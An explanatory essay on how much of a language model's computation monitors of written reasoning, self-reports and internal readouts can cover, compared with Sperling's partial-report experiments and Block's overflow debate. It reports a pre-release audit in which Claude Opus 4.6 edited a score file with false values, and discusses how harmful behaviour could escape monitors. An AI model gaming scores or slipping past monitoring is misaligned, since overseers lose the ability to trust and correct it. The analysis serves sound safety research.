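# Whether monitors that read a model's reportable states miss most of its computation

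## Reportable states, monitors and the meaning of coverage

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that continues text. In AI safety, monitoring a model means having a person or another program read what it writes or computes to flag unsafe behaviour. Many monitors read the model's answer or the reasoning it writes beforehand. Some newer ones read internal states that the model could put into words but has not. Both kinds miss a good deal of the model's processing because it never takes a form the model could report.

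How much these monitors miss is a separate question from how much of what they miss matters for safety. Psychologists have studied a similar pair of questions about people since 1960, when experiments began to measure how much a person sees beyond what they can name. A monitor's coverage is the share of some stated total that it can read, and it depends mostly on which total is chosen.

### How a language model computes

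A model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. A selection rule picks one, usually one of the highest-scoring, and the program adds it to the sequence. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer sequence. Models produce essays, computer code and instructions to send an email by repeating these steps.

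The model turns incoming tokens into scores through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that passes from layer to layer. The vector's value at one layer and one position is called an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's maker Anthropic, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Across the layers, attention components bring in information from earlier positions, and components called MLPs transform what has accumulated at a single position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get the scores for the next token.

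Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects invited responses to that study. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the fact that the previous one was "Michael". The MLPs use this combination as a key to look up what the model has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago, and write it into the activation. This happens before anything in the sentence calls for a sport. Later in the sentence, the model retrieves the part it needs and "basketball" gets the highest score. The model doesn't output "Chicago", although it computed that association too.

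A model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass through its layers. It can get around this limit by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, and many current models do so at length before they answer. This text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought.

### What makes a state reportable

A state is reportable if the system can put its content into words when asked. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines "verbalizable information" in nearly the same way, as what a model does not output but could. In Nanda's example, Chicago is plausibly reportable, since the model would name it if asked about Jordan's team. Other contents do not seem reportable. Gurnee and colleagues found a component of Claude's activations that responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, but the words their readout attached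 to it had nothing to do with page numbers.

The phrase "when asked" is ambiguous, because a question can itself make information reportable. In one experiment, the same researchers gave Claude a passage set in the past. When the task was only to supply the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the words its activations disposed it to say. When the task was to say when the events took place, "past" did appear among them, at tokens in the same passage. Tense is therefore reportable if the standard is what the model could say after a question, but not if the standard is what it was already disposed to say. A monitor that reads activations without asking questions detects only information that meets the second, stricter standard.

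### Three kinds of monitor

Some monitors read a model's written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested one on factual questions that came with a hint attributed to an authority, and the monitor correctly distinguished answers that changed from those that did not. Nanda explains that written reasoning is informative because hard problems need more sequential steps than one pass through the model allows, so training pushes the model to write out its intermediate results. That pressure weakens as larger models fit more steps into a single pass. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this monitoring to work, including that hard reasoning requires the text and that the text reflects the actual computation. Outsiders may also be unable to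 see the full text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 reasoning models give users only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic offers raw text, a summary or neither, depending on the setting.

A monitor can also ask the model about itself. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the answers reflect the model's internal states. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the vector for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. Claude reported lightning when the conversation reached the question, and did not say the word earlier. Across many concepts, it named the implanted one in most trials. The content of a self-report can therefore follow an internal state. It is less clear whether the model can tell that there is anything to report. When the researchers implanted nothing but began Claude's reply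 with a claim to have noticed a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", though the readout had also shown "elephant" during the prompt, so even this reply may have reflected an internal state. Self-reports about method are less reliable. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point to earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

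The last kind of monitor reads internal states that the model is poised to put into words. Anthropic's tool for this is the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes the model to say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that held the score instead. The readout showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" over the sentence in which it settled on the edit. Anthropic takes "realistic" to reflect an aim of making the numbers look plausible. That is a likely reading, but the lens only lists words, and the person reading them has to infer how they are connected.

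Internal monitors can also read activations that the model cannot report. One such monitor is a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out one chosen piece of information. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites recent studies in which probing internal states recovered more than reading the corresponding text. However, someone must know in advance what the probe should look for.

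### Access, experience and the global workspace

Research on people has its own terms for the gap between processing and report. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness" that scientists had tended to conflate. A mental state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel a cut.

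Block's worry was about method, as Butlin, Shiller and colleagues explain in their response to the Anthropic study. Researchers decided whether people had experienced a stimulus by asking them, but a person might forget an experience before they could report it, and the researchers would then record no experience. The claim that people experience more at a moment than they can access and report is called overflow. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme defend it. Daniel Dennett, Naccache and others reply that access is all there is to consciousness, in which case people could not have experiences they cannot access.

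Global workspace theory tries to explain how access arises. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and a 2001 paper by Dehaene and Naccache became one of its standard statements. On this account, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A store of limited capacity connects them. When a piece of information gains a place in the store, the brain broadcasts it to all the processors at once, including those that produce speech, so the person can report it. Posture, face perception and the parsing of sentences can run without this broadcast. The store's limited capacity explains some familiar lapses, such as when people absorbed in a task fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

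If, as the theory holds, deliberate choices have to pass through a small shared store, then someone who reads only the store sees little of the system's activity but much of its deliberation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has developed something that functions like such a store, and they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are privileged, in that the model can report them, reason with them and put them to many uses. They are not yet convinced that these representations form one unified stream. If contents instead reach speech and action by several independent routes, a readout that works well on one route could miss decisions that take another.

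### Four totals

"Most of its computation" could mean most of the variance in the model's activations, most of the features in them, most of the causal influence on its outputs, or most of the decisions that matter for safety. It can't be measured by counting arithmetic operations, because the multiplications in a layer act on the whole activation and none of them belongs to the reportable part alone.

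A monitor can read a small share of the variance in a model's activations and still cover most of the decisions that matter. Suppose a company lets a language model approve invoices and monitors only its reportable states, which account for 5% of the variance in its activations. Over a month, the model approves 20 payments even though its activations carry clear signs of fraud. For 18 of these payments, a word such as "fake" appears among the reportable states. No such word appears for the other two, which go to regular suppliers whom the model pays by a well-practised routine. The monitor therefore covers 90% of the decisions that matter. A second monitor that read the other 95% of the variance, most of which concerns grammar, layout and position on the page, might do far worse.

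Variance measures how much an activation's numbers move around their average from one token to the next. The sum of the squared movements can be divided into a part that the reportable states reproduce and a remainder. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues put the reportable part, as their lens approximates it, at no more than 10% in any layer. This is the strongest figure in support of the view that monitors reading these states miss most of the model's computation, but it doesn't account for how the model uses the movements.

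A sparse autoencoder is a trained tool that splits activations into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. In the same study, the share of features that match reportable words peaked at about 15%, after the researchers excluded those that merely indicate the next token. This share gives every feature equal weight, whatever its content and whether it fires once in a million tokens or on every line. The result also depends on the autoencoder and on how close a match must be to count, and the researchers warn that a single feature may mix reportable and unreportable content.

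Causal influence is the effect that changing an activation has on the output. The researchers took 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out which country a clue points to before answering something about that country, and swapped the model's representation of the intermediate for another. Swapping only the reportable part, which carried roughly 10–15% of that representation's variance, changed the answer to the one that fitted the new intermediate on 61% of trials. Swapping only the rest did so on 28%. Some of that effect came from later layers that rebuilt the concept in reportable form. When the researchers held the reportable part at its original values while swapping the rest, the rate fell to 6%.

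By this measure the small part has most of the causal influence, but 61% is the success rate of an intervention, so it does not follow that 39% of the influence lies elsewhere. The choice of task matters even more, because any share of causal influence is specific to the tasks used to measure it. These questions require reasoning in steps, but when the model only had to continue a Spanish passage, it kept writing Spanish even after "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in its reportable states.

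A safety team cares about the last total, the decisions that could do harm, and nobody has measured coverage of it. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that reading reportable states is enough to monitor a model's alignment. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become as automatic as grammar, like the two routine payments in the invented case. Their lens might also fail to show a plan clearly if no single token names its central idea.

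Even a good figure for this total would describe what a monitor can read, not what it catches. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, on security vulnerabilities, probes and interventions gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behaviour. Yet a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common category. In the experiment with the authority's hint, the monitor succeeded, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. Success at flagging therefore cannot be used to measure coverage. The monitor's own record of what it has read cannot be used either, because it omits the decisions the monitor missed. The list of decisions has to come from another source.

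## Sperling's letter displays of 1960

An experimenter who chooses what a person will see already has an outside list of this kind. The psychologist George Sperling used one to investigate a claim that people in experiments had made since the 1880s. After glimpsing a card of letters for a fraction of a second, they named a few of the letters but insisted that they had seen more. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) pointed out that asking "What did you see?" is a poor test of that claim, because a complete answer would have to include whatever the person had already forgotten.

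Sperling borrowed a solution from school examinations. A short test can show roughly how much a student knows, as long as the student does not learn the questions too far in advance. Once each card had gone, Sperling chose a small part of it at random and asked people to report that part. He used many such answers to estimate how much of the whole card they had available.

### The four-letter limit

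Sperling tested five observers in twelve sessions each. An observer looked into a tachistoscope, a device that lights a card for an exact time, and pressed a button. Half a second later the card appeared for 50 milliseconds, so briefly that eye movements were rare. Each card had between three and twelve symbols in one, two or three rows. The letters were all consonants, so that nobody could read the display as a word, and some cards also had digits. Observers wrote what they had seen in a grid of squares and guessed where they were unsure. A symbol counted as correct only if it was in the right place.

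In a procedure called whole report, observers tried to write down every symbol on a card. They got 4.3 right on average, with individual averages from about 3.8 to 5.2. The average was between 4.1 and 4.3 for six letters, however Sperling spaced them, and 4.3 for twelve symbols. It didn't change systematically when he varied the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds. Because this average, called the span of immediate memory, depends on the person and hardly at all on the display, it can't indicate how much information a display made available.

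### Estimating what observers had available

In the second procedure, partial report, a tone indicated which row the observer should write down. A high tone meant the top row, a middle tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. The tone began as the light went off. A row had at most four symbols, so the answer fitted within the observer's memory span.

On the twelve-symbol cards, observers correctly reported 76% of the row that the tone indicated, or about three symbols out of four. They had not known which row the tone would pick, so Sperling treated the row as a random sample of the card:

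letters available = fraction of the cued row reported × letters displayed = 0.76 × 12 ≈ 9.1

That is more than twice the 4.3 symbols of whole report. The lowest estimate for any observer was 8.1 and the highest was 11.0.

The calculation works even if observers know some rows better than others. Suppose that when the tone sounds, an observer has *a* letters available from the top row, *b* from the middle and *c* from the bottom. If the three tones are equally frequent, the average report is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, and multiplying by three gives the total. *The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* (2024) describes researchers as typically making a stronger assumption, that participants treat all rows equally. Researchers need that assumption only if they extrapolate from a single row. Sperling gave each observer the same number of high, middle and low tones, so his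 averages covered the whole card.

The calculation requires that the letters available to the observer not depend on which tone is coming, so the cue must be random. Suppose someone can take in only four letters and always reads the top row. If the experimenter always asked for the top row, this person would score four out of four, and multiplying by three would give twelve letters. With random cues, they would score four on the top row and zero on the other two. The average is 4/3, and multiplying by three gives the correct total of four.

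The cue must also follow the display. An observer who heard the tone well beforehand could attend only to the cued row. Every row would then get a high score, even though the observer never had more than one available at a time. A tone that comes a few hundredths of a second early makes little difference, because people need time to act on it. When Sperling sounded the tone 50 milliseconds before the card appeared, accuracy on the twelve-symbol cards was 82%, not much above the 76% he found with a tone at the end of the display.

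Sperling treated 9.1 as a lower bound. Better conditions might always improve a partial report, so the method cannot give an upper bound. The display may also have limited the score, since the gap between partial and whole report was still widening as he added symbols. Sperling cites supporting evidence from unpublished experiments by a colleague, Averbach, in which observers shown displays of up to 16 letters initially had about twelve available.

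### How quickly the extra letters disappear

Delaying the tone samples the same information at a later moment. Sperling's averages for the twelve-symbol cards were as follows.

| When the cue came | Share of cued row correct | Symbols available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the card appeared | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the card disappeared | 76% | 9.1 |
| 1 second after the card disappeared | 38% | 4.6 |
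| No cue (whole report) | – | 4.3 |

After one second, partial report had almost no advantage left. Much of the loss came early, with one observer losing most of the letters beyond his memory span within about a quarter of a second. A later replication, *Readout From Iconic Memory and Selective Spatial Attention Involve Similar Neural Processes* (2007), found that a cue 200 milliseconds after the display worked about as well as one before it, but a cue at 500 milliseconds gave lower accuracy.

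Sperling proposed that the extra letters survive for a moment as a fading visual image. Observers told him that the display still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the display ended. Accuracy in both whole and partial report fell to about half when a bright blank field followed the card instead of a dark one. The lamp's afterglow could not explain the persistence, because the lamp gave off no visible light after 150 milliseconds and Sperling later reproduced the main findings with a lamp that had almost no afterglow.

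According to the philosopher Ian Phillips's *Perception and iconic memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser named this brief store iconic memory in 1967. It is still a standard part of accounts of memory. *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) describes a large, precise store that appears to hold "essentially everything we see" but fades within about 250–300 milliseconds of a stimulus disappearing, after which people keep only about three objects in working memory. Sperling's results don't support so strong a claim about capacity, since his fullest cards had twelve symbols and observers missed about a quarter of each cued row.

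### Cueing by category instead of place

Sperling also tried asking for symbols by kind. Each card now had two rows of four symbols, each with two letters and two digits. A short tone meant the observer should write only the digits, and a long tone only the letters. The observer had to report four of the eight symbols, the same number as when reporting a single row.

This time partial report had almost no advantage over whole report, an estimated 0.2 of a symbol, even though the tone began just before the card appeared. Telling observers well in advance which kind of symbol to write did not help either. One observer gained about two symbols from an early tone, but the gain disappeared when the tone came immediately after the card.

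One explanation is that iconic memory holds shapes and their positions before the observer has sorted the shapes into letters and digits. A person can turn to the top row without knowing what is in it, but to pick out the digits they must first identify the symbols, which uses up the time that the cue was meant to save. Results collected in *Iconic store and partial report* (Chow, 1985) fit this account, since cues based on colour, brightness, size or shape do produce an advantage. Observers who were given the instruction in advance could not select by category even while the card was in front of them, so the store had not necessarily lost anything that the card contained. They may have been unable to search either the card or the store by category.

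Layout is a possible alternative explanation, since a row is compact, whereas the letters on Sperling's mixed cards were scattered among digits. In *Effects of cued-set spatial arrangement*, Fryklund always asked people for five red letters in a grid of 25 and found that the letters' arrangement had a highly significant effect. Chow then tested whether a better arrangement would make category cues more effective. Six practised observers saw cards with three letters, three digits and three other symbols. On some cards the members of one category formed a triangle, but this did not help. With a cue immediately after the display, the estimate was 6.29 items out of nine for rows and 4.55 for categories, against 3.46 in whole report.

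Chow concluded that category cues gave no advantage. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the category estimate was still about one item above whole report, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance with only six people. Chow also conceded that the triangles may have been hard to see. Merikle had reported in 1980 that selection by category worked. Chow objected that Merikle gave the cue before the display, but that timing cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Sperling's observers gained little from an early category cue.

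Other experiments have tested what else the store preserves. *The Short-Term Retention of Depth* (2021) reviews work by Reeves and Lei, who made rows of letters appear at different distances. People saw the depth easily, but it did not improve cued recall at any delay. Either the store does not hold depth or depth fades from it too quickly to help. In *Iconic Memory is not a Feature Soup*, Catington, Saffar and Pratte (2024) reject the view that the store holds loose features, such as colours and edges. That view follows from some theories in which attention joins features into objects.

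The estimate of how much observers have available depends on the cue. If Sperling had cued only by category, he would have found almost nothing beyond the four symbols of whole report and could easily have concluded that nothing more was available.

### Objections to the estimate

Whole report takes longer than partial report, but forgetting some letters while writing down others can explain at most part of the difference, because partial-report scores fall when the cue is delayed by one second, even though the report is just as short. In a more direct test, Sperling had observers write down both rows of an eight-letter card, and a tone signalled which to write first. They got 69% of that first row right, compared with 90% when it was the only row they had to write. Since accuracy fell even for the row written first, the loss cannot all have come from forgetting during the writing. Sperling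 thought observers chose which letters to remember while the image was still fading, before they began to write. He did not rule out some interference from the letters written first.

Guessing has little effect on the result. Observers had to fill every required square, so some guesses must have been right by chance. Sperling calculated that correcting for this would remove at most about 0.4 of a letter on the twelve-symbol cards. Even if the whole correction were subtracted from the partial-report figure, that figure would still be 8.7 letters, compared with 4.3 for whole report.

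Guessing which tone would come was a more serious problem. With long delays, observers learned to concentrate on one row and hope it was the one they would have to report. One of them, a faculty member, said he switched to this strategy when the delay exceeded 150 milliseconds. At shorter delays he made 19 errors in one row and 21 in the other. At longer delays he made 4 in his favoured row and 26 in the other. In response, Sperling used cards with three rows, trained observers with tones that came just before the card, and told them to treat the task as reading rather than memory.

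This strategy makes the decay curve harder to interpret, but it can't produce the high estimate at short delays. When the cues are random, a correct guess about the row raises the score on some trials and a wrong guess lowers it on others. The average estimate for someone who retains only four letters will therefore be four, whichever row they favour.

Merikle had a different objection, that neatly spaced rows look like groups, so the layout might make reporting by row easier and inflate the estimate. Chow tested this with twelve students and nine-letter cards arranged as distinct rows, distinct columns or an even square. Half the students reported by row and half by column. When the cue followed the display, a layout that matched the direction of report made no reliable difference. With an immediate cue, the row group had an estimated 6.78 letters available, compared with 3.58 in whole report,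 and the column group had 5.47, compared with 3.51.

Practice mattered much more. Chow's students showed no reliable advantage for partial report in their first session, and the advantage appeared only after 96 trials. Chow sometimes had to spend a quarter of an hour assuring people that the task was possible. *The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* reports three experiments with no partial-report advantage, and notes that several earlier studies had the same result. These results mean that Sperling's figure describes practised observers working under favourable conditions. People who showed no advantage may still have had extra information available but not yet been able to use the cue.

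### Information and experience

The experiment shows that, for a fraction of a second, people have more information available than they can give in a full report. The extra letters are still reportable in the sense that a person can name those in any one row if asked soon enough, but the person cannot name the letters in all the rows together.

Sperling's result doesn't establish that people experience every letter in detail. He used the term "visual image", but defined it by behaviour, meaning that the observer acts as though the card were still there and the same visual conditions continue to affect their performance. *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* (2022), which extends his method to natural images, describes the claim that people experience all the letters as controversial. Block later used the result to argue for overflow. Phillips objects that the tone itself may determine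 which letters people come to experience.

As Phillips (2016) explains in *No watershed for overflow*, both sides accept that people represent the identities of most or all of the letters, but disagree about whether those representations are conscious. Sperling's data are also compatible with people storing the letters' shapes and identifying them only after the cue. The estimate of about nine letters holds in either case, because it depends only on what observers could write down when asked.

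A system can hold more information than it can report, so a monitor that relies on reports may miss some of it. Asking about randomly chosen parts of the information can measure the difference if the possible questions cover all of it, each question arrives while the relevant part is still available and identifies that part in a way the system can use, and someone other than the system already knows the answers.

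## Cues given after the display has gone, and Block's overflow argument

Sperling's observers lost nearly all their extra letters within a second. In the 2000s, researchers in Amsterdam found that people could still use a cue given a second or more after a display had gone, if they had to compare the display with a later one instead of naming what was in it. Ned Block used these results to argue for overflow, the view that people experience more than they can access. His main critics deny that the experiments show that the extra information is conscious.

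### Detecting a change after a delay

People often fail to notice a change in a scene if a blank screen separates the old view from the new one. This failure, called change blindness, might occur because they kept only a few items from the old view, or because they kept many more but lost them when the new view arrived. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) tested the second possibility in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*. Participants saw a textured display containing rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then a second display in which one rectangle might have turned. They detected changes better when a cue during the grey interval marked the place to check. A cue helped at any point in the interval but not after the second display appeared, which suggests that the second display overwrote a large memory of the first.

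In another of their experiments, a first cue marked the wrong rectangle and a second marked the right one. People did as well as with a single cue, so attending to one item had not erased the others. The cue also helped when size changes and orientation changes occurred in random order, which suggests people had kept both properties.

In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) measured how many items people keep in memory. Ten volunteers with three hours of practice saw 4, 8, 16 or 32 horizontal and vertical rectangles for a quarter of a second. When a second display appeared, they said whether one cued rectangle had changed orientation, which happened on half the trials. The other rectangles turned 90 degrees on every trial, so nobody could succeed by comparing the overall patterns.

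On some trials the cue came 10 milliseconds after the first display. On others it came one second after, either while the screen was still blank (a retro-cue) or when the second display was already showing (a post-cue). Since the retro-cue and the post-cue followed the first display by the same delay, forgetting over time can't explain a difference in performance between them.

The researchers converted the answers into a number of items with a formula that corrects for guessing. Suppose someone remembers *K* of the *N* rectangles. On a fraction *K*/*N* of trials, the cue marks a rectangle they remember and they answer correctly. On the rest, they guess "changed" with some probability *g*. They then detect a share *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)*g* of the changes, which is the hit rate. They correctly call a share *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)(1 − *g*) of the unchanged rectangles unchanged, which is the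 correct-rejection rate. Adding the two rates cancels *g* and leaves 1 + *K*/*N*, so

*K* = (hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1) × *N*

Someone who detects 85% of the changes among eight rectangles and correctly identifies 90% of the unchanged ones gets a *K* of 0.75 × 8 = 6.

Block's *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011) reports that with the earliest cue, volunteers had about 30 of 32 rectangles available when these were white on a black background. They had about 20 available when the rectangles were red on an equally bright grey, which leaves a weaker after-image. A flash of light before the cue removed this difference, and Sligte and colleagues concluded that the earliest memory depends mainly on the retina continuing to respond.

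Neither the colours nor a flash affected the memory that the retro-cue revealed, and it held more than ten rectangles beyond the four or so that volunteers could compare with a post-cue. But when an irrelevant display of similar rectangles appeared before the retro-cue, performance fell to the post-cue level. Sligte and colleagues therefore called this memory fragile visual short-term memory, in contrast to the robust store of about four items that survives a new display.

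Twenty other volunteers did the task with eight rectangles and longer delays. Block gives the results as follows.

| Delay before the cue | Available with a retro-cue | Available with a post-cue |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| About 2.5 seconds | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| About 4 seconds | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The retro-cue still had an advantage at 5.5 seconds, but post-cue performance had also dropped by then, possibly because volunteers were losing concentration. The researchers claim that the fragile store lasts at least four seconds.

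Grouping rectangles into a few larger shapes, which would leave people fewer things to remember than the count implies, wouldn't alone produce the difference between the cues because it would help with either kind. Turning all the other rectangles did make the post-cue task harder, and a control experiment with 40 people found that this inflated the gap by about 20%. With letters and digits or astrological symbols, which are hard to group, both totals were lower, but the retro-cue total was still about twice the post-cue total.

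The size of the advantage depends on the materials. Block reports that another laboratory, using colours and odd shapes that people confuse more easily, found gains of 30% and 40%, compared with at least 80% in Amsterdam. It is also uncertain whether fragile memory and working memory are separate stores. As evidence that they are, Block cites an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex impaired working memory but not fragile memory. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, points to critics who think there is a single store, in which a cue stabilises an item and protects it from interference. On either account, people held usable information about more items than they could compare after the second display appeared.

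### From stored detail to experience

Block's argument, which he made in 2007 and defended in 2011, runs roughly as follows.

1. People in these experiments say that they saw all or almost all of the items, and that they kept an image of the whole display.
2. A cue to any item improves performance, so people must hold specific detail about most of the items until the cue comes.
3. Working memory, which people need in order to report or compare items, holds only about four.
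4. Therefore, people experience more items in detail than they access.

The conclusion follows only if the detail that people held was part of their experience. It could instead have been an unconscious record, while they experienced only fragments or the gist of most items. Block argues that conscious detail is the better explanation, because it agrees with what people say about their experience and he finds no independent evidence for such detailed unconscious visual memory. He also objects to assuming that the detail was unconscious unless there is powerful evidence otherwise.

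Block also cites a task that requires mental images. People see 12 dots in a five-by-five grid, and a few seconds later another 12 appear and stay on the screen. Together, the two sets would fill every place in the grid but one, and people have to find the empty place. If they imagine the first set on top of the second, the gap is easy to see. Their errors indicate that they remembered about 90% of the first set, and they report using an image. But the 12 dots may form a few familiar shapes, so the Amsterdam experiments are stronger evidence that people hold more than four separate items.

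### Whether the cue changes the experience

In 2011, Phillips questioned whether partial reports can be added up. Someone who hears a high tone reports about three letters from the top row, and presumably experienced those letters. To conclude that the person experienced about nine letters, we have to assume that their experience of the top row would have been the same if the tone had been low. Phillips argues that this assumption may be false, although it seems obvious because the tone comes after the letters have gone.

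In postdiction, an event after a stimulus changes how people experience the stimulus. For example, if two dots move towards each other, meet and move apart, people may see them either pass through each other or bounce. A sound near the moment the dots meet makes people more likely to see a bounce, even if it comes 150 milliseconds after they meet. In backward masking, a second image makes an earlier one hard or impossible to see. One experiment briefly showed a tilted line, then the well-known picture that looks like either a vase or two faces. When people saw the area around where the line had been as background, the picture interfered most with their perception of the line if it came about 600 milliseconds later.

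Sperling's cues worked up to about 300 milliseconds after the display had gone, which is within the range of these effects, so the tone might help determine which letters a person experiences. They would experience the top row in detail after a high tone and the bottom row after a low tone, but never more than four or five specific letters on a single trial. Sperling's sum would still be a correct estimate of the number of letters stored, but it would combine letters from experiences that never occurred together.

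Defenders of overflow can reply that people experience all the letters and quickly forget most of them. Masking raises the same question, since a person who denies seeing the first image may have forgotten it. In one masking experiment, people detected a hidden disc better when they had to answer within about half a second than when they could take their time. This shows that their brains processed the disc, but the experimenters left open whether anyone experienced it. Phillips argues that a case for overflow has to rule out the possibility that people never experienced all the letters, and that Sperling's data don't rule it out.

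Phillips accepts that postdiction is implausible in the Amsterdam experiments, where the cues appeared up to four seconds after the first display had gone, and he offers a different explanation. Volunteers chose between two answers, "changed" and "unchanged", and unconscious information can guide choices of this kind. He cites a study of kaleidoscope pictures in which people were over 80% accurate at picking out the ones they had seen before, and did better when a distracting task had weakened their conscious memory. A rectangle in the second display might likewise just look changed, even if the person had never experienced its earlier orientation.

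The capacity formula can't rule this out. It corrects for blind guessing, but it counts a guess improved by unconscious information as partial memory for an item.

Block has two replies. In a version with coloured drawings, volunteers also had to pick the original drawing out of four. They could both detect the change and identify the original for about four items with a retro-cue, but for only just over one with a post-cue. Block thinks conscious memory explains this better than unconscious influence. He also cites a direct test of unconscious memory, in which people judged whether a faint, masked grid was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a clear one shown up to five seconds later. When they said they had seen nothing, they were right just over 55% of the time.

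That is much worse than performance in Amsterdam. If volunteers have five of the eight rectangles available, they should answer correctly on about 81% of trials, whereas a 55% success rate implies less than one rectangle. The comparison favours Block but isn't conclusive, because the grid was deliberately hard to see and the rectangles were not. A clear stimulus might leave a much stronger unconscious trace. The kaleidoscope study shows that people can be right around 80% of the time without consciously remembering the pictures, although they may still have experienced them at first sight. Phillips suggests that, in the test with four drawings, unconscious exposure to the original could make it feel more familiar than the other three.

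### Whether anyone could test for experience without access

In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), Cohen and Dennett object to all theories that separate experience from the functions by which people act on it and report it. They imagine surgeons who isolate the colour areas of a patient's brain. The areas respond to a red apple exactly as before but can't send signals to the rest of the brain. The patient recognises the apple and says it has no colour. If red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because that too would require a signal from the isolated areas.

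A theory that places colour experience in the activity of those areas implies that the patient experiences red while sincerely denying it. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against such a theory if the patient's denial doesn't. Connecting the areas to a loudspeaker wouldn't help test it, because they can't choose or phrase a message. If the surgeons added those abilities, reports of red would probably follow, but only because a wider system now had access to the information.

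Block replies that overflow doesn't require experience of this kind. The representations of the rectangles in the Amsterdam experiments aren't isolated from the rest of the brain, and people can report any rectangle when cued. Overflow requires only that people don't access most of these representations, even though they could. This reply works for overflow, but the objection has more force against theories like Lamme's, on which activity circulating within the visual areas is sufficient for experience even if it never affects what the person says or does.

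Phillips also thinks that Cohen and Dennett prove less than they claim. At most, they show that science can't study experience that has no function. An experience might affect someone's emotions without being available for reasoning or report, or it might become available only after they turned their attention to it. Either way, it would have effects researchers could look for. He adds that it is just as unclear how anyone could confirm the opposite theory, that experience always requires access.

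### Accessible and accessed information

If people can report whichever rectangle is cued, all the rectangles seem to have been accessible from the start. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, concludes that the experiments do not undermine the link between experience and accessibility. Block's own definition of access consciousness seems to support this objection, since it only requires a content to be available, whether or not the person uses it.

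Block answers with a comparison to a lottery, where any one person could win even though not everyone can. Similarly, working memory could take in any one of the rectangles, but not all of them at once. So most of the rectangles must go unaccessed on each trial, but that doesn't mean any of them is inaccessible.

This reply keeps overflow as a claim about capacity but gives up a more ambitious one. Schlicht quotes a 2007 passage in which Block considered experiences that a person could not know about in certain circumstances. Later, in a reply to Richard Brown's blog post *Cognitive Access*, Block wrote that his evidence was not evidence for consciousness without accessibility. Brown still preferred the theory that experience requires cognitive access, which he thought explained how an experience comes to be someone's own. Block thought intuitions about this were too obscure to decide the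 matter.

How far the parties still disagree depends on how easily a person must be able to use content for it to count as accessible. Phillips discusses the hypothesis that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available, meaning that the person can use it without further processing. An uncued rectangle fails this test because the person must attend to it before comparing it with anything. If availability after a shift of attention is enough, the rectangle passes and the experiments do not count against the link between experience and access.

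Dehaene and Naccache divide information in a similar way in their version of global workspace theory. Some information in the nervous system can never enter the workspace, some would enter if the person attended to it, and a small amount is already there. Dehaene and his colleagues hold that only information in the workspace is conscious, while Block thinks that information that would enter with attention can be conscious too.

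### The methodological puzzle

In 2012 Block bet that this dispute would be settled within a decade. Six years later, Phillips saw no consensus and argued that researchers did not know how to reach one. To study experience, they must first sort cases into conscious and unconscious by what people report or deliberately do, but reports and deliberate actions are also the evidence for access. They therefore start with cases that appear to have both experience and access, or neither. It is hard to see how such cases could show whether one can occur without the other. Block had pointed out this puzzle himself.

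One of Block's examples, which Schlicht discusses, shows the difficulty. During an intense conversation, you realise at noon that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block says you experienced the noise all along and gained access to it at noon. But you might have experienced it only dimly until then, or your brain might have registered it without any experience. Your report at noon fits all three accounts.

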